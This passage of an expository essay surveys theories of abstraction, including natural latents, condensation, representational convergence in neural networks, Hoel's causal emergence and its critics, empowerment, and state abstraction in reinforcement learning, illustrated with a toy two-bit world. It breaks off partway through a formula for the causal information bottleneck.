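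Soto replied that the pressure gives no information about where one particle is, so anyone tracking the particle should group the microstates differently. Wentworth answered that agents cannot choose which macrostates they track. An agent's instruments determine which states it can tell apart, and the agent can only choose to discard more information. Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses, and Wentworth agreed.

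That left the question of whether an AI with an unusual goal, such as one about molecular details, might form abstractions that people can't follow. Wentworth compared such an agent to a player who learns only late in a game what counts as winning. Until then, the player benefits from collecting resources, information and general-purpose tools. An agent with this kind of goal benefits from learning many abstractions and being able to pick up new ones. Wentworth thinks people have this ability, so they could understand a goal about molecules once they paid attention to it. Soto found this plausible and added that agents can extend their senses by building instruments such as thermal cameras. However, he wanted a more quantitative argument.

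Wentworth's proviso about time matters a lot here, because a goal can affect which summary is best by determining how far ahead the agent has to look. In the two-bit world, an agent that wants N to equal 1 at the next step needs to know N, while one that cares about step ten gains almost nothing by knowing it, even if the two agents have identical instruments.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat published a related theory in 2025. In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains it with an information desk that has a fixed list of questions to answer. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it bears on. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total length of the fetched notebooks. Copying a fact into two notebooks is wasteful when a visitor's questions require both notebooks, and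 putting unrelated facts in one notebook is wasteful when a visitor needs only one of those facts.

In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latents and their lengths are entropies. The total length includes only the information that each notebook adds to the more widely tagged notebooks the clerk fetches with it. This total is never less than the joint entropy of the answers. Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation if the total equals this minimum for every set of questions.

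In the two-bit world, the two questions could be "What is the state at step 0?" and "What is the state at step 10?". We can put K in a notebook tagged with both questions and each value of N in a notebook of its own. Answering either question alone then takes 2 bits, which is the minimum. Answering both takes 3 bits, although the answers contain only 2.992 bits of information. The excess of 0.008 bits is K's mediation error. If the second question is about step 1 instead, the excess rises to 0.531 bits. We could then put the complete first state in the shared notebook and record separately whether N flipped. Answering both questions would now take the minimum number of bits, but answering the second alone would take 2.469 bits instead of 2. This excess is the redundancy error of the complete first state.

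Gillen and Chiang showed in 2026 that this correspondence is general. Any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation with a single shared notebook. Conversely, a good condensation gives a weaker kind of natural latent for any subset of the variables. This weaker latent can be worked out when any single variable is missing, but not necessarily from each variable alone.

Condensation can also describe concepts at several levels. One of Gillen and Chiang's examples has 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. All the clusters have the same shape, and clusters in the same group lie near each other. The whole set has no natural latent, because a single latent that made all the points independent would have to include the centre of every cluster, and no single point reveals all four. A condensation can have one notebook for the common shape, one for each group's position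 and one for each cluster's centre. It also has notebooks for the details of individual points, which natural latents leave out.

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same questions. For any set of these questions, the notebooks tagged with at least that set in one condensation together determine the corresponding notebooks in the other, and vice versa. Two people may therefore divide material differently between general and specialised notebooks, but what they have at each level and above must match. For imperfect condensations, the theorem bounds the mismatch.

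Perfect condensation is often impossible, even approximately. Consider three questions about the two-bit world at one moment: the value of K, the value of N, and whether they match. Any two of the answers are independent, so putting anything in a shared notebook means reading more bits than necessary to answer some single question. But any two answers also determine the third, so three separate notebooks use 3 bits to store 2 bits of information. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is required. The rule that a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag also seems artificial to him, though the results depend on it.

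In a 2026 follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski stresses that agents must start with the same questions, although they need not agree on the answers. He also discusses a defect in the version of the theory that measures actual strings of symbols. Recording one toss takes a whole symbol, 0 or 1, even if the coin lands heads 99,999 times in 100,000, so a notebook about the coin's bias saves nothing. Combining several tosses into one question solves this. Using symbols of different lengths might too, but Demski hasn't fully worked out that option.

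In his 2026 research agenda, Eisenstat relaxes the requirement that each relevant variable alone must reveal a latent, and requires only that any large enough collection of them reveal it. He expects the latents of two such condensations to correspond one to one if the latents bear on clearly different sets of variables. Without that separation, he expects a few latents in one condensation to determine each latent in the other. He admits that his examples are still rather artificial. A picture of a tree is harder, because an observer can't learn the tree's shape without seeing some of its branches, which makes the large-scale and small-scale latents hard to separate. The Ising model near its critical temperature has the same difficulty at every scale. Eisenstat wants to know what his theorem implies about two different renormalisation schemes for that model.

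According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and prefers to say that agents can share concepts without there being one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this view, because it also determines a correct set of latents under certain conditions.

### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite neural networks as evidence that different minds converge. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. One test gives a set of pictures to an image network and their captions to a language network. For each picture, it finds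 the k other pictures whose points are nearest, does the same for the picture's caption among the other captions, and counts how many of these neighbours match. Huh and colleagues found more overlap between more capable models.

However, larger networks can score higher without being more alike, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. On many measures that compare whole representations, two unrelated networks score higher the more values they use per input. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer networks give 576 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, repeating the whole procedure and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

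After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the global measures. The overlap between neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not converge. By chance, two unrelated networks would share just under 1 percent of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports similarities of 0.595 to 0.881 between independently trained language models on one of the global measures, but such figures are hard to interpret without a shuffled baseline.

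Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two differences, since the local measure recorded which items were neighbours while the global ones also depended on distances. The paper adds a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links two models share. Networks converged on this measure too. The paper then gives each shared link less weight the more its length differs between the two models. At a moderate setting, a 1 percent difference reduces a link's weight to 0.37. Convergence was weaker at stricter settings, both locally and globally.

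*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, two learners with different training objectives agree on which pairs of items are closer together than others, but not on the distances, because each learns the same relation through a different increasing function. This suggests that the variables networks share will preserve an ordering rather than a scale.

The overlap between image and text representations also depends on how many items researchers compare. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number from 1,024 to millions, the proportion of shared nearest neighbours fell. The proportion stayed stable when the neighbourhoods grew along with the dataset, and for pairs of networks trained on the same type of data, it was stable either way. The paper concludes that images and text lead to "shared coarse semantics, not shared representations". This counts against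 the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis but fits the theory of natural latents quite well. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" leaves out most of what is in the photograph, so any variable that can be worked out from either one alone has to be coarse.

Some evidence also suggests convergence at the level of individual units. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scored how selectively each unit in trained networks responds, as a stand-in for whether it represents a single concept. Units with higher scores were more likely to have counterparts in another network. This held for every pairing of four image networks, for units in the visual cortex of macaques and, more weakly, for three small language models.

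### Agreeing with each other and being right

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes two properties that could both be called "convergence". A training method has statistical identifiability if it always leads to the same representation, apart from a simple transformation such as a rotation. It has structural identifiability if that representation also corresponds to the variables that actually generated the data. Comparing networks with each other tests only statistical identifiability.

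Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), prove a result of the second kind. LeJEPA trains a network on pairs of related inputs, such as two nearby frames of a video. It pulls the representations of each pair together while keeping the representations of all the data spread out in a Gaussian cloud, so that they can't collapse to a single point. The theorem makes the following assumptions about the hidden variables behind the data:

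- They are independent of one another, and each changes independently of the others.
- They have the same distribution in both members of a pair.
- Each one's new value is a function of its old value plus independent noise.
- They are Gaussian, so that each changes according to z′ = ρz + √(1−ρ²)η, where η is fresh noise and ρ is between 0 and 1.

If the representation has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, a network that fully achieves both training goals recovers all of them, up to a rotation or reflection.

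The proof depends on how strongly different functions of a hidden variable correlate between the two members of a pair. If the variable itself has a correlation ρ of 0.9, the quadratic part of any function of it has a correlation of only 0.81, and the cubic part 0.729. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the two members less alike, so the best representation is linear. Klindt and colleagues also prove that the Gaussian is the only distribution in this class for which the guarantee holds, and that small failures in training lead to limited errors. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, taking some standard lemmas as given. In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, LeJEPA recovered up to 1,024 hidden variables almost perfectly.

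The theorem assumes that every hidden variable has the same ρ, so it doesn't cover a world like the two-bit one, where one variable lasts and another fades. Suppose one variable had a correlation of 0.9 and another 0.5. The proof uses the Gaussian goal only to keep the outputs uncorrelated and equally variable. Under that condition alone, a network with two outputs would do best to represent the first variable and its square, whose correlation is 0.81, and would ignore the second variable.

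The evidence from networks trained on real data supports a more modest conclusion. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence is compatible with models developing similar useful structures from large datasets, whether or not the models are approaching reality itself. The datasets also all come from people, who photograph objects about their own size, over fractions of a second, and write captions about what interests them. People have chosen the scale, the instruments and the division into parts before training begins. When several networks find the same structure in such data, that is good evidence that the structure is there and doesn't depend on one training method. It is much weaker evidence that a system observing molecules every nanosecond would find the same variables. The macaques are a more independent comparison because they never trained on captioned photographs,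 but they too have primate eyes and live among objects of roughly human size.

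## Causal emergence: when a coarse description shows stronger causes

The theories so far treat a good coarse description as one that loses little of what matters. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, goes further and claims that a coarse description can contain more causal information than the complete one. He introduced this idea, which he calls causal emergence, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. If he is right, even an agent with unlimited memory and perfect instruments would have a reason to prefer coarse variables.

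### Effective information

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures causal information with an imagined experiment in which an experimenter puts a system into each of its n states equally often and records the next state. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the state the experimenter set and the state that followed. Because the experimenter sets the states, EI does not depend on which ones the system usually visits.

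A light switch that always works has an EI of 1 bit. If the bulb comes on only 80 percent of the time when the switch is up, and never when it is down, EI falls to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 positions, each giving a different brightness, has an EI of 8 bits.

The maximum for n states is log₂ n bits. EI falls below it if one state can lead to several others, or if several states tend to lead to the same one. Hoel measures these two effects separately:

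determinism = 1 − H(next state | present state) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next state) / log₂ n

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Here H is entropy, and the experimenter still sets every state equally often. Determinism is 1 when each state has only one possible successor and 0 when every state is equally likely to lead to any next state. Degeneracy is 0 when all next states are equally common overall and 1 when every state leads to the same next state.

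### A system with four states

In one of Hoel's examples, a system in state 1, 2 or 3 jumps at random to one of those three states at each step, while a system in state 4 stays there. If the experimenter sets the four states equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits. Once the present state is known, the remaining uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, for states 1, 2 and 3, and zero for state 4. The average is 1.189 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

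Suppose we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a macrostate A and relabel state 4 as B. Each then always leads to itself. If an experimenter sets the system to A and B equally often, the EI is 1 bit, which is more than the complete description gave. The difference grows with the size of the system. With 999 interchangeable states and one that always leads to itself, the complete description has an EI of 0.011 bits and the coarse one has 1 bit.

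Hoel compares macrostates to an error-correcting code. Suppose someone uses the four-state system to send twelve binary digits. Assigning a pair of digits to each state would let them finish in six steps, but any pair assigned to state 1, 2 or 3 would arrive correctly only a third of the time. Hoel's sample message uses those states four times, so it has a 1 in 81 chance of arriving intact. Sending one digit at a time, with A for 0 and B for 1, takes twelve steps and never fails.

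### Where the extra information comes from

The coarse experiment differs from the fine one in two ways. It ignores the differences between states 1, 2 and 3, and it sets state 4 half the time instead of a quarter of the time. We can make each change without the other:

| Description | How often the experimenter sets each state | Information about the next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | A quarter each | 0.811 bits |
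| Coarse | A three quarters, B a quarter | 0.811 bits |
| Coarse | A and B half each | 1 bit |
| Complete | States 1, 2 and 3 a sixth each, state 4 half | 1 bit |

Merging the states doesn't change the score if the experimenter keeps setting them as often as before. Setting state 4 more often raises the score with or without merging. The whole gain therefore comes from changing how often the experimenter sets each state.

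Hoel acknowledges that coarse models "warp" this distribution. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry under any distribution of inputs. Empowerment, a measure of an agent's control, is based on this quantity. Hoel notes that the EI of any coarse description cannot exceed the capacity of the complete system, which is 1 bit for the four-state system.

Another of his examples leaves states out instead of merging them. Six of the system's eight states jump to any state at random, and the other two stay put. EI is 0.63 bits for all eight states and 1 bit for a model without the six noisy ones. The second model describes the same system when an experimenter uses only the two states that stay put.

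### Aaronson's criticism and Hoel's reply

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the whole effect "a normalization issue". He used an example without noise, in which seven of eight states lead to state 1 and the eighth stays where it is. Determinism is 1, but degeneracy is 0.82, so EI is only 0.54 bits. Merging the seven states raises EI to 1 bit. The calculation uses equal frequencies for the microstates and then equal frequencies for the macrostates, although equally frequent microstates would give the merged state a frequency of 7/8. If the two sets of frequencies had to match, the microstate would always be at least as informative as the macrostate, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate.

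In a longer reply on his blog, Hoel argued that matching the frequencies would make the strength of a large-scale cause depend on irrelevant details. For example, a perfectly reliable light switch might have three times as many arrangements of atoms that count as "up" as "down". Matching the frequencies would mean setting it to "up" three-quarters of the time, which would lower its score from 1 bit to 0.811, even though the number of arrangements doesn't affect how well the switch works. Hoel also denied any conflict with the data processing inequality, the theorem behind Aaronson's point. Shannon showed that a good code lets people send information reliably through a noisy channel, and Hoel thinks macrostates make causal relationships more reliable in a similar way.

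Hoel is right about the switch, but his argument applies equally to the complete description. An experimenter who can set all four states in the earlier example doesn't need to set each a quarter of the time, and could instead alternate between states 1 and 4 to get 1 bit. Similarly, Shannon's codes help people use a channel's existing capacity without increasing it. The example shows that choosing microstates uniformly is a poor way to control this system and that the macrostates suggest a better one, but it doesn't show that the complete description is missing any causal information.

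### Ambiguous interventions

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raise two further objections. One is that setting a macrostate can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol includes high-density and low-density forms. If these have different effects on heart disease, raising total cholesterol has no definite effect unless we specify how much of each form to add. Hoel resolves this ambiguity by treating an intervention on a macrostate as an equal mixture of interventions on its microstates.

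Eberhardt and Lee show that the resulting measure can favour merging states with clearly different effects. One of their examples has these transition probabilities:

| Present state | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Next state 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

EI is 0.6787 bits for the three states and 0.6788 bits after merging the first two, so Hoel's rule merges them. But state 1 leads to state 3 twice as often as state 2 does. The coarse description gives a 15 percent probability of moving to state 3, which is wrong for both.

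Eberhardt and Lee then change the first row to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Both states now lead to state 3 with a probability of 10 percent, so the merged variable has closure. But merging them now lowers EI from 0.761 to 0.758 bits, so the rule keeps them apart even though they have the same effects on the coarse variable. Before the change, the rule merged them even though their effects on that variable differed.

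### Coarse-graining before or after a time step

Their other objection concerns the order of operations. A researcher who wants a coarse description over two time steps can merge states first and then run the coarse model for two steps, or can work out the complete two-step probabilities and merge states afterwards. Eberhardt and Lee think both routes should give the same description. (In their terms, abstraction should commute with marginalisation, which here means leaving out the intermediate time.)

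With EI, the two routes usually disagree. In one three-state system, states 1 and 2 each lead to state 3 half the time, and Hoel's rule of maximising EI merges them over one step. Over two steps, the complete description has an EI of 0.052 bits and the merged one 0.049, so the rule keeps the states separate, even though the merged model still gives exact two-step probabilities.

Eberhardt and Lee blame both problems on the uniform distribution, which comes from the analyst, not the system. They recommend using only the effects of interventions, P(Y | do(X)), and coarsening a cause according to which effects matter. A goalkeeper who needs to know only whether a penalty is going left or right can ignore most details of the kick, but predicting exactly where the ball will cross the line requires many more of them.

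### More causation or a better explanation

People who accept Hoel's numbers can still disagree about how to interpret them. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, points out that Hoel relies on an interventionist account of causation, in which a cause is something one could set to change something else. Anyone who sets a macrostate must also set some microstate. A higher score for the macrostate therefore can't mean that it has causal powers the microstate lacks, since "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system".

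The philosopher Dewhurst concludes that causal emergence is epistemic, meaning that coarse descriptions can improve predictions and explanations without adding causes to the world. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which later writers defined as one that supports predictions and describes something more efficiently than a complete list of its details. Coarse descriptions aren't arbitrary, because whether a pattern meets this definition is an objective question, and Dewhurst thinks EI could help to answer it. The four-state example supports his reading, because the system can carry 1 bit under either description.

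Hoel wants more than this because of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's well-known argument that if microscopic events are enough to cause everything that happens, nothing is left for large-scale events to cause. In the original theory, causation still happens at only one level, whichever has the highest EI. Aaronson rejects the assumption that there is only one. A dropped rock falls because someone let go of it and also because spacetime is curved, and neither explanation excludes the other. If he is right, nobody needs a measure to decide which level contains the true causes.

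### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel later acknowledged "holes and flaws" in the original mathematics, as he put it in *Now published*, a post announcing a new version. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, sets out that version, which the journal *Patterns* published in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*. It begins with two "causal primitives". For a cause c and an effect e, they are

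sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | a cause other than c)

Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields. Almost all of them combine these two quantities or closely related ones, and every measure showed causal emergence in a simple model. This is good evidence that the effect is not peculiar to EI, but it is weaker as independent confirmation, because measures built from similar quantities tend to agree.

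The new score for a description is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1. Hoel also uses a version based on entropy, determinism minus degeneracy, which equals EI divided by log₂ n. EI is in bits, while this version is the fraction of the possible information that a description achieves. For the four-state system, merging the first three states raises this fraction from 0.41 to 1.

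Hoel follows a path from the complete description to a coarse one, merging a few states at a time, rather than picking a single description. He allows only coarse descriptions consistent with the complete one. To test this, he starts the system in each possible state, follows it for five steps, and discards any coarse description whose probabilities differ from the true ones. The path ends at the description with the highest score or, if several tie, the one that merges the fewest states.

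Hoel credits each scale along the path with the amount by which it raises the score, a step he calls apportioning. The complete description keeps its original score, so large-scale causes add to small-scale ones and no longer replace them. He also measures how evenly the gains are spread across scales using their entropy, which he calls emergent complexity. In two otherwise similar eight-state systems, it was 1.67 bits when most of the gain came at the coarsest scale and 2.07 bits when intermediate groupings contributed more.

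### The two versions in the two-bit world

The complete description of the two-bit world has four states. We can reach K alone by forgetting N first when K is 0 and then when K is 1:

| Description | Number of states | Original score (EI, in bits) | 2025 score | Gain in 2025 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both bits | 4 | 1.531 | 0.77 | |
| K, and N only when K is 1 | 3 | 1.272 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
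| K alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Under the original theory, the complete description scores higher than K, and no other grouping could have beaten it. Hoel proves that causal emergence in the original sense requires asymmetry between states. The two-bit world has none, because N is equally likely to flip in every state, so setting the states equally often already reaches the system's capacity. Even over ten steps, when N has lost nearly all its information, the complete description scores 1.008 bits against K's 1 bit.

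The 2025 score rises when we drop N, because N accounts for half the size of the complete description but much less than half of its information. The scores, 0.77 for the pair and 1 for K, equal the predictive efficiencies that Shalizi and Moore's method gives. Both methods divide information about the next state by the size of the description. They differ in whether the present states occur naturally or an experimenter sets them, but here each state is equally likely in both cases, so the results are the same. Hoel contrasts his theory with those that treat macrostates as useful compressions, but the 2025 score brings it closer to them.

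### All the groupings at once

A single path can miss important scales, so Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, examine every possible way of grouping a system's states (52 ways for five states, 4,140 for eight). They keep a grouping only if it scores higher than every finer grouping it could have come from.

One of their examples has a starting state, two states that form a cycle and two end states. Only five of the 52 ways to group these states add anything, and the one that adds most separates the start, the cycle and the end. For the two-bit world, the same method keeps four of the 15 groupings: the complete description, the two that omit N for only one value of K, and K alone. It excludes N alone and the variable that records whether the bits match, which both score only 0.53.

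Jansma and Hoel also designed systems, some with 877 possible groupings, in which a single coarse grouping accounts for all the gain in causal strength. They built these systems from cycles in which the system either stays in its current state or moves to the next. Only merging a whole cycle simplifies it, by producing a macrostate that the system never leaves. In larger networks of 40 states, they could shift most of the gain from fine to coarse groupings by making new states more likely to connect to states that already had many connections.

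### How far the new version answers its critics

Jansma and Hoel write that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply. Aaronson's is indeed much weaker against the new score. If we set the macrostates of the four-state system three quarters and one quarter of the time, to match the microstates, the score still doubles from 0.41 to 0.81, so emergence no longer requires changing the interventions. But both descriptions carry 0.811 bits, and the score rises only because the coarse one has a maximum of 1 bit instead of 2. The new version avoids Aaronson's objection because it no longer includes the claim that the coarse description carries more information.

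Hoel's consistency test also prevents ambiguous interventions, at least in Eberhardt and Lee's example. States 1 and 2 have different chances of leading to state 3, so the test forbids merging them. But Jansma and Hoel dropped the test, reporting that it made no significant difference to their results. Without it, the ambiguous merger scores 0.68 against 0.43 for the complete description, a much wider margin than under EI.

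As for the order of operations, the new score favours the same merger in Eberhardt and Lee's example whether it is applied to one step or two, but this does not hold for every system. In the Ehrenfest model of 40 molecules, the number in the left chamber has closure. Over one step, that number scores 0.75 and the full list of locations scores 0.91, because only one molecule can move, so the list stays almost unchanged. Over a hundred steps, the number scores about 0.011 and the list about 0.005. Which description scores higher therefore depends on the interval.

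The new version does not answer Dewhurst's objection. A gain in the causal primitives is still a difference between two descriptions of the same events, even if, as Hoel argues, the microscale lacks that gain by definition. Dividing causal credit among descriptions makes the theory more flexible but does not show that any of them adds a cause.

Coarser descriptions also can't score higher than a complete description that is deterministic and reversible, because its score is already 1. The ring of cells under rule 150 has such a description, so describing it by its parity doesn't raise the score, even though parity is conserved. Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears in such cases, but thinks they have little to do with ordinary science. He argues that a model with no uncertainty would have to include the entire universe, and then nobody would be outside it to intervene. On this view,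 causal emergence depends on what a model leaves out, much as dissipation depends on what an agent doesn't know.

### Information that only the whole provides

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, use "causal emergence" in a different sense, to mean that a whole system gives information about its future that its parts do not give separately. Their method, information decomposition, separates information that only one part provides, information that several parts duplicate, and synergy, which is information available only from the parts together.

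Yuan, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) that a system meets this definition if the synergy between its present and next states is greater than zero. The synergy can take two forms. In downward causation, a collective property helps predict what an individual part will do. In causal decoupling, it helps predict only later collective properties. Hoel objects that the measure depends on how often states occur naturally. For example, in a ring of components that copy one another perfectly, the result depends on how varied the starting states are, even though the causal connections are always the same.

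This definition gives another ranking in the two-bit world. If K and N are equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither bit alone gives any information about whether the two will match at the next step, but together they give 0.531 bits. The match is therefore emergent, even though an agent's effect on it fades as quickly as its effect on N. K is not emergent, because it is one of the parts. Under rule 150, parity is emergent, because no single cell in a random row gives any information about it. But each cell's next value likewise depends on a combination of three present cells, so the definition also counts combinations that last only one step as emergent.

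## What an agent can control, as against what it can predict

Hoel's imagined experimenter can put a system into any state, but real agents have only certain actions available, and these often have no influence on the things that are easiest to predict. A driver who parks a car can both control and predict where it will be tomorrow. People can use tide tables to predict the height of the sea years ahead, but they can't raise or lower it. Someone who drops a stone into a pond controls the ripples for a few seconds, after which the surface looks much as it would have without the stone. Nobody can predict when a particular radium atom will decay or make it decay sooner.

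An abstraction built for forecasting can therefore be wrong for choosing actions. A locked door and an unlocked one both stay shut if nobody touches them, so someone forecasting how an empty corridor will look can treat them as the same, but someone who wants to go through the door has to distinguish them.

We can represent all four cases by adding two bits to the two-bit world. T, the tide, switches between 0 and 1 at every step, and F is a fresh toss of a fair coin at every step. The agent can set K and N but can't influence T or F.

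| Variable | Bits its present value gives about its value ten steps later | Bits the agent's action gives about it after one step | Bits the agent's action gives about it after ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 0.008 | 0.531 | 0.008 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, measure an agent's control by the largest number of bits that its actions can transmit to its own later observations:

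empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent's sensors read afterwards. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could draw its actions from, so empowerment is the capacity of a channel from the agent through the world and back to its sensors. It measures potential influence, which an agent has even while it does nothing. The calculation involves no goal, whereas POWER averages over many possible reward functions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

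Only effects that the agent can perceive count. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but Klyubin and colleagues remark that a patient who never perceives the result will never know about this control.

Suppose the agent sets K and N once and reads all four bits later. K contributes 1 bit to the agent's empowerment, and N contributes 0.531 bits after one step or 0.008 after ten. These contributions are largest when the agent sets K and N by separate fair coin tosses, because N is equally likely to flip from either value. The total is 1.531 bits after one step and 1.008 after ten, when nearly all of it comes from K.

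This seems to support defining power over lasting variables only if there aren't too many fading ones. An agent that could set and read a thousand bits like N would still have about 8.3 bits of control through them after ten steps, against 1 bit through K. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets the modeller exclude such effects by including in its definition a sensor that selects which components of the future state the agent seeks to control. Empowerment can therefore measure control over a given set of variables, but someone has to choose the set.

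When the agent can act also matters, because the fading of N matters little if the agent can keep resetting it. If it can set both bits at every step, its empowerment over the final state is 1.531 bits however long the period, because the last action is always recent. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures influence over the whole sequence of states and lets each action depend on everything that has happened before it. By that measure, setting both bits for ten steps gives 15.3 bits, about a third of them through N.

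Knowledge can raise empowerment too. Suppose a lamp is wired to turn on either when its switch is up or when it is down. Both wirings are equally likely, and the agent doesn't know which one it has. Whatever position it chooses, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so the choice transmits no information. Once the agent knows the wiring, the same switch gives it 1 bit of control. Klyubin and colleagues call such facts "context" and suggest that an agent could work them out from its own experience.

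### Merging states for decisions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers usually model its world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the possible states and actions, the rewards, and the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) says that an abstraction in this setting should still allow nearly optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and make planning or learning faster.

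Bisimulation is a way to merge states without losing anything that matters to the decision. It merges states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a,

- both states give the same reward, and
- P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a) for every merged group C.

The second condition is strong lumpability, applied to each action separately. If the agent is rewarded whenever K is 1, bisimulation reduces the 16 states of the enlarged two-bit world to two. If the reward depends on N, bisimulation keeps N, no matter how quickly N fades. If the reward depends on T, bisimulation keeps T, although no action can affect the tide. We can therefore use bisimulation to find which variables matter for a given goal, but not to decide which variables a goal should be defined over.

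Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, consider the case without a fixed goal. They want to test AI systems in simulated worlds before release, and ask how simple such a world can be if the system inside must never distinguish it from the full version. They group histories of actions and observations if, for every possible sequence of future actions, those histories lead to the same probabilities of future observations. This extends causal states to agents that act. The grouping separates a locked door from an unlocked one, for example, because trying the handle gives different results.

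The resulting machine, the ε-transducer, is the smallest model that relies only on information from the past. Any model that an agent could calculate in real time reduces to it by bisimulation. Allowing negative "probabilities" can make the model even smaller, but nobody can run such a model to produce sample histories, and its states are hard to interpret. In the enlarged two-bit world, the ε-transducer must include K, N and T, since each helps to predict what the agent will observe next, and can omit only F. An agent with no fixed goal therefore has to keep track of effects that fade and of things it can't influence.

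### Leaving out what the agent can't control

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, try to remove uncontrollable variables even when they affect the reward. They imagine someone who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible:

| | Affects the sunlight in the room | Doesn't affect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controllable | The curtain | A bird that the movement scares away |
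| Uncontrollable | The weather | A distant plane |

They argue that only the curtain matters to the decision, because opening it is the best plan whatever the weather, the bird and the plane do.

In general, an agent can ignore an uncontrollable variable y if y changes by itself and does not influence the controllable variables, x, and if the reward is a sum, r(x) + r(y). The expected total of r(y) is then the same for every plan, so it can't affect which plan is best.

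Sailing breaks the first condition, because the wind moves the boat. Rewarding an agent only when K equals T breaks the second, because the agent can succeed every time if it takes account of the tide but only half the time if it doesn't. Strictly speaking, the curtain also breaks the second condition, since the light that enters depends on both the curtain and the weather. The agent can ignore the weather only because opening the curtain never does any harm. If opening it also let heat escape, the best choice would depend on how sunny the day was.

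Many splits between x and the other variables can fit the same data, including one that puts everything in x. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise their model for each bit of information x holds about the agent's observations. Their method worked better than earlier ones in simulated robot tasks with added distractions. But *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reported that the method's results varied and that it performed only moderately when there were distractions.

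Recent systems use these distinctions in different ways. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four kinds of information but stores them separately. It feeds the agent's actions only to the two controllable groups and predicts the reward only from the two relevant ones. On tasks without distractions, it scored 14 percent higher than the model it was built on. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns without any rewards and chooses actions using only the controllable part. This works well against a moving background but fails when the view of the task is blocked by an obstruction, which can matter a great deal to the agent even though the agent can't control it.

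### Interventions on coarse variables

A variable can also predict an outcome without giving any control over it. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) gives the example of mutations in a mouse gene. Laboratory strains are heavier than strains descended from wild mice, so a mutation more common in the wild-derived strains predicts low body weight even if it has no effect on weight.

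For example, suppose that half the mice are light wild mice and half are heavy laboratory mice. A harmless mutation occurs in 90 percent of the wild mice and 10 percent of the laboratory mice. Knowing whether a mouse has the mutation gives 0.531 bits about whether it is light, but introducing the mutation into a mouse doesn't change its weight. In the ordinary information bottleneck, those 0.531 bits would count as worth keeping.

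The causal information bottleneck instead looks for the summary Z of a variable X that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I_c(Y | do(Z)).

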